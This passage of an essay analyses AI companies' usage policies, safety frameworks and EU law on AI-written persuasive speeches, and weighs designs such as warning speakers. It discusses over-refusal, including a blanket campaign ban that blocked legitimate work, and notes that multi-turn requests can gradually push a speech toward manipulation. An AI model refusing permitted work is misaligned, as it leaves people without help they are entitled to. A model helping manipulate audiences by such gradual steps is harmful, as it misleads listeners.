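Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a usage policy that banned all use of Claude for political campaigning and lobbying, which would have ruled out an ordinary stump speech. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The narrower version still prohibited targeting voters based on their individual profiles.

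The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It no longer has a clause on targeting voters. It prohibits false or misleading information in political contexts, fabricated statements from candidates, and automated messages to voters at scale that hide their artificial origin. A truthful speech that plays on one group's fears breaks none of these rules.

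Anthropic forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", a clause that could restrict ghostwriting of every kind. It probably wasn't written with sermons in mind, since "submit" suggests a student or an author handing in work to be assessed, and the clause appears in a list of fraudulent practices. If it did apply to sermons, many of the clergy who use Claude without telling their congregations would be breaking the policy.

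### Other developers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have relied more on general bans. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars trying to deceive people with misleading claims about democratic processes or with false claims that a human alone created the content. A senator who told a reporter that she had written every word of an AI-drafted speech would break the second ban, but one who said nothing about who wrote it might not.

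Meta's policy for its Llama models similarly forbids users to present the output as human-generated. But people can download those models and run them privately, so Meta can't enforce the rule by closing their accounts. Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions. In a much looser policy published in January 2025, xAI asks users to obey the law, avoid harming people and "be a good human".

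### Moral speech outside elections

The most specific of these rules concern elections, probably because elections have fixed dates and identifiable victims, and companies expect to be blamed if something goes wrong. OpenAI describes 2026 as the second major election year since generative AI became widely available. AI companies don't make similar preparations for Easter sermons, although ministers speak to large audiences that trust them.

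As a result, the same passage can fall under a precise rule or a vague one depending on what the speaker wants. OpenAI's rule on political targeting applies directly to the speaker who used Arthur Hale's fall to frighten retirement-home residents before a vote. If a minister used the same story to get the same residents to leave money to his church, that rule wouldn't apply, because the request wouldn't be political.

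Some general clauses might protect audiences outside politics. Anthropic prohibits deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, and gives pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples. A judge might well count frightening pensioners into changing their wills as such a practice. But the clause would not obviously cover a sermon that frightened teenagers about hell, which some churches consider a duty and some critics consider cruel. A developer that wrote a precise rule for that sermon would have to take a position on religious teaching, so leaving it to general principles may be wise, although audiences outside politics then depend more on the model's judgment.

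### Six requests under the rules

The table applies the written rules of the two companies with the most detailed documents. A particular model may respond differently.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A sermon on forgiveness | Help | Help |
| A sermon urging votes for a ballot measure | Help, because a person will deliver it; don't turn it into mass emails | Help, if it isn't false or misleading |
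| A general stump speech | Help; OpenAI gives almost this example | Help, though the 2024 policy prohibited it |
| The same speech tuned to retirees' fears | Refuse under the October 2025 rule, and offer a version for everyone | No rule against targeting; weigh the likely harm |
| A eulogy with an invented memory | No specific rule; by default, avoid misleading the mourners | The honesty rules don't apply if the son knows; the ban on misleading information about people and events might |
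| A closing argument with a false fact | Refuse if the model knows it is false | Prohibited as misleading information about an event |

The companies differ most over the fourth request. OpenAI's rule is clearer here, but it would also prohibit some fair speeches to retirees. Anthropic's approach can allow those speeches only if Claude can distinguish fears that are relevant to the vote from fears that aren't.

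Read literally, Anthropic's policy treats the last two requests alike, because its ban on misleading information about a person or event covers both an invented fishing trip and a false claim about a van's speed. Most people would think the false speed is worse, because it might lead a jury to deny an injured cyclist compensation. But the cyclist's lawyer can correct it, and nobody at the funeral is likely to challenge the fishing story.

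Whether the user knows the statement is false also matters. If the son asks for an invented memory, Claude isn't deceiving him. But if a hired celebrant asks for a eulogy and Claude adds the fishing trip without saying it is invented, Claude has misled its user, and the constitution's honesty rules apply.

Under Anthropic's extra requirements for legal advice, anyone who uses Claude to prepare legal documents for another person to sign or file must first have a qualified person review them. A statement that a tenant reads aloud at an eviction hearing isn't clearly such a document, even if it makes the same claims as one. Having a person deliver the text weakens the protection in this case, because the tenant may be the only one who reads it before the judge hears it.

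### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Developers also have safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI used to include persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, and it rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. In April 2025 it removed the category and chose to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The rules on speeches therefore matter more at OpenAI now.

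In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. But it covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and a congregation listening to a sermon doesn't interact with the model. An assistant that made ten thousand preachers more manipulative could therefore raise the concern behind the threshold without clearly meeting its wording.

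The European Union has a legal limit in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
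3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Most speeches would fail the last condition. A misleading paragraph about an emergency room might change a few votes, but it would be hard to show that those votes caused significant harm. The insulin sermon could meet all four, but a lawyer for the developer could argue that the preacher used the technique and the AI system only supplied text. The article covers effects as well as aims, which weakens this defense but doesn't clearly defeat it.

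### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed their developers' published rules. Each model answered prompts based on those rules, and a model from the same developer judged the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time. Both companies have since replaced these models. The method measures consistency more than correctness, because a developer's models may share the same misreading of a rule.

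Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports much higher scores on a narrower test. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 percent).

Including legitimate requests was important because it meant a model that refused everything would have scored only 50 percent. But the examples Anthropic gives are easy to classify. Harder tests would include a eulogy, or a speech that misleads as a whole even though every sentence is accurate.

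The models did less well when the misuse unfolded over a conversation. In simulated attempts to run influence operations, with fake personas and fabricated content, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. People also write speeches over several messages. A speaker might ask for an honest paragraph about hospital closures, then for more emotion, then for a mention of what happened to Arthur Hale. Each request looks reasonable on its own, so a model that judged only the latest message could miss how the requests together had changed the speech.

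Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. With safeguards off, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. This result matters more for scaled messaging than for speeches, but it supports OpenAI's decision to treat the two differently, because automated persuasion can reach people without a human speaker.

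### Treating the speaker as a full safeguard

A developer could decide that once a person agrees to deliver the words, the assistant need not worry about the audience. One argument for this policy is that the speaker freely chooses to say them, which is also the basis for the argument that only the speaker is responsible. Listeners can also see who is talking and question her or vote against her. The policy would also end nearly all refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). This would help people who can't hire a human writer when an assistant turns them down, such as a tenant with no lawyer.

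Speakers often fail as a safeguard. Many people barely edit what an AI writes for them, and some, like Bill Oliver, don't seem to read it before delivering it. A speaker who trusts an invented crime figure won't correct it, and neither will one who wants to deceive the audience.

The assistant also cannot verify that the user will give a speech. Someone could ask for remarks to give at a town hall and then paste the text into 50,000 emails. OpenAI would not detect this by limiting an account's activity, because it would see only one request for one speech. The damage is smaller than it sounds, because the sender has only one general text for everyone, and the campaign rules are mainly aimed at the production of thousands of different texts.

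### Applying the limits on direct persuasion

At the other extreme, a developer could make an assistant follow the same rules when writing for a speaker as when talking to a user. Listeners hear the same sentences whether the assistant or a person delivers them, and a manipulative paragraph is still unfair when a candidate reads it. If the rules differ, people can use a speaker to get around the stricter ones.

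Assistants have to be unusually restrained when they speak for themselves. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing political views with equal depth. Under those standards, a stump speech would give the opponent's case as much time as the candidate's, and a closing argument would harm the client. People accept one-sidedness from an advocate because they know which side she is on, but they should not have to accept it from an assistant that millions of people consult for information.

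Anthropic's blanket ban on campaign content was stricter still, and the company dropped it after users described the legitimate work it prevented. Such a ban would also affect a first-time school board candidate more than a senator, because the senator would turn to her speechwriter and the candidate probably doesn't have one.

Part of this design is worth keeping, because what an assistant tells the speaker about a draft is addressed to its own user. When the assistant comments on a crime figure in the speech, it should be as careful as if the speaker had asked for the figure directly.

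### Judging the likely effect on the audience

A developer could instead have the assistant estimate how the speech will affect the people who hear it. This approach covers moral speech as well as political speech, because a sermon can be dangerous even when no election is involved. It also makes the audience, which has no part in the conversation with the assistant, the main consideration. Anthropic's constitution already takes roughly this approach to serious harm.

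The effect of an ordinary speech is very hard for the assistant to estimate, because it can't see the audience and may not know, for example, that the vote is on the evening after a funeral. An honest speech can have a larger effect than a manipulative one, so the size of the effect alone doesn't show whether a speech is manipulative. To apply Tarsney's standard, the assistant would have to predict whether the speech would move listeners toward or away from what they would believe if fully informed. On most contested questions, that would require deciding which side was right.

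That can lead to political bias. If an assistant considers fear about immigration exaggerated and fear about the climate justified, it will find one party's speeches manipulative more often than the other's. Even a slight bias would affect every speaker who used the same model. People also disagree about where the limits should be. In 2025, OpenAI compared the public's views with rankings based on its Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time, but the disagreements clustered around political content and other limits on speech.

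The estimate is more reliable in extreme cases. An assistant doesn't need to know much about a congregation to predict what will happen if diabetics stop taking insulin.

### Helping fully and warning the speaker

The last design resembles the duty in the speechwriters' code of ethics to confront a client about misleading material. The assistant writes the speech but points out false statements and manipulative passages to the person who will deliver it. After drafting the misleading paragraph about the emergency room, it might add:

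> Listeners may think that two thousand people a year need urgent treatment at night. The doctors' figure is thirty-eight, and the plan would pay for two more ambulance crews. Do you want to mention either?

The note leaves the decision to the speaker, who may know something the assistant doesn't, perhaps that the previous speaker will have just given both figures. OpenAI's new Model Spec takes a similar approach in an example that Mowshowitz quotes, about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility of regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

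A mistaken warning also does less damage than a mistaken refusal. Suppose 1,000 people ask for speeches to retirees, and 100 of the drafts exploit a fear unrelated to the vote. The assistant correctly flags 90 of those but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 fair drafts. If it refuses every flagged request, it turns away 90 speakers whose drafts were fair. If it only warns them, they can read the note and carry on. If a third of the 90 speakers who were correctly warned then change the passage, 30 audiences will hear a better speech. The numbers are invented, but an assistant that sees far more fair speeches than manipulative ones will make many of its mistakes on the fair ones.

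The biggest objection is that speakers may ignore the warnings. Röttger and colleagues warned writers about AI drafts, but the writers didn't edit more as a result. A note about a particular sentence may work better than that general caution, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a large effect. Speakers will stop reading the notes if every draft has several, but if a draft has none, they may assume that the assistant has checked everything, including facts it couldn't check.

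Warnings could be politically biased too. A developer could test for this by giving the model matched speeches from both sides, much as Anthropic does when it tests whether Claude treats opposing views with equal care. (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent on that test.) Equal numbers of warnings wouldn't prove that a model was fair, because if models make more false claims for one side, as they did in the 2024 election experiments, a good fact-checker will flag that side's speeches more often. The developer would have to check whether the flagged claims are false as well as count them.

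A warning is useless when the speaker already knows that the passage is false. Cole's lawyer, for example, knows that the figure for Cole's speed is false, so the assistant should decline to write it. The son who wants the fishing story also knows that it is false, but the assistant could reasonably point out the problem once, offer to build the passage around a real memory, and leave the choice to him.
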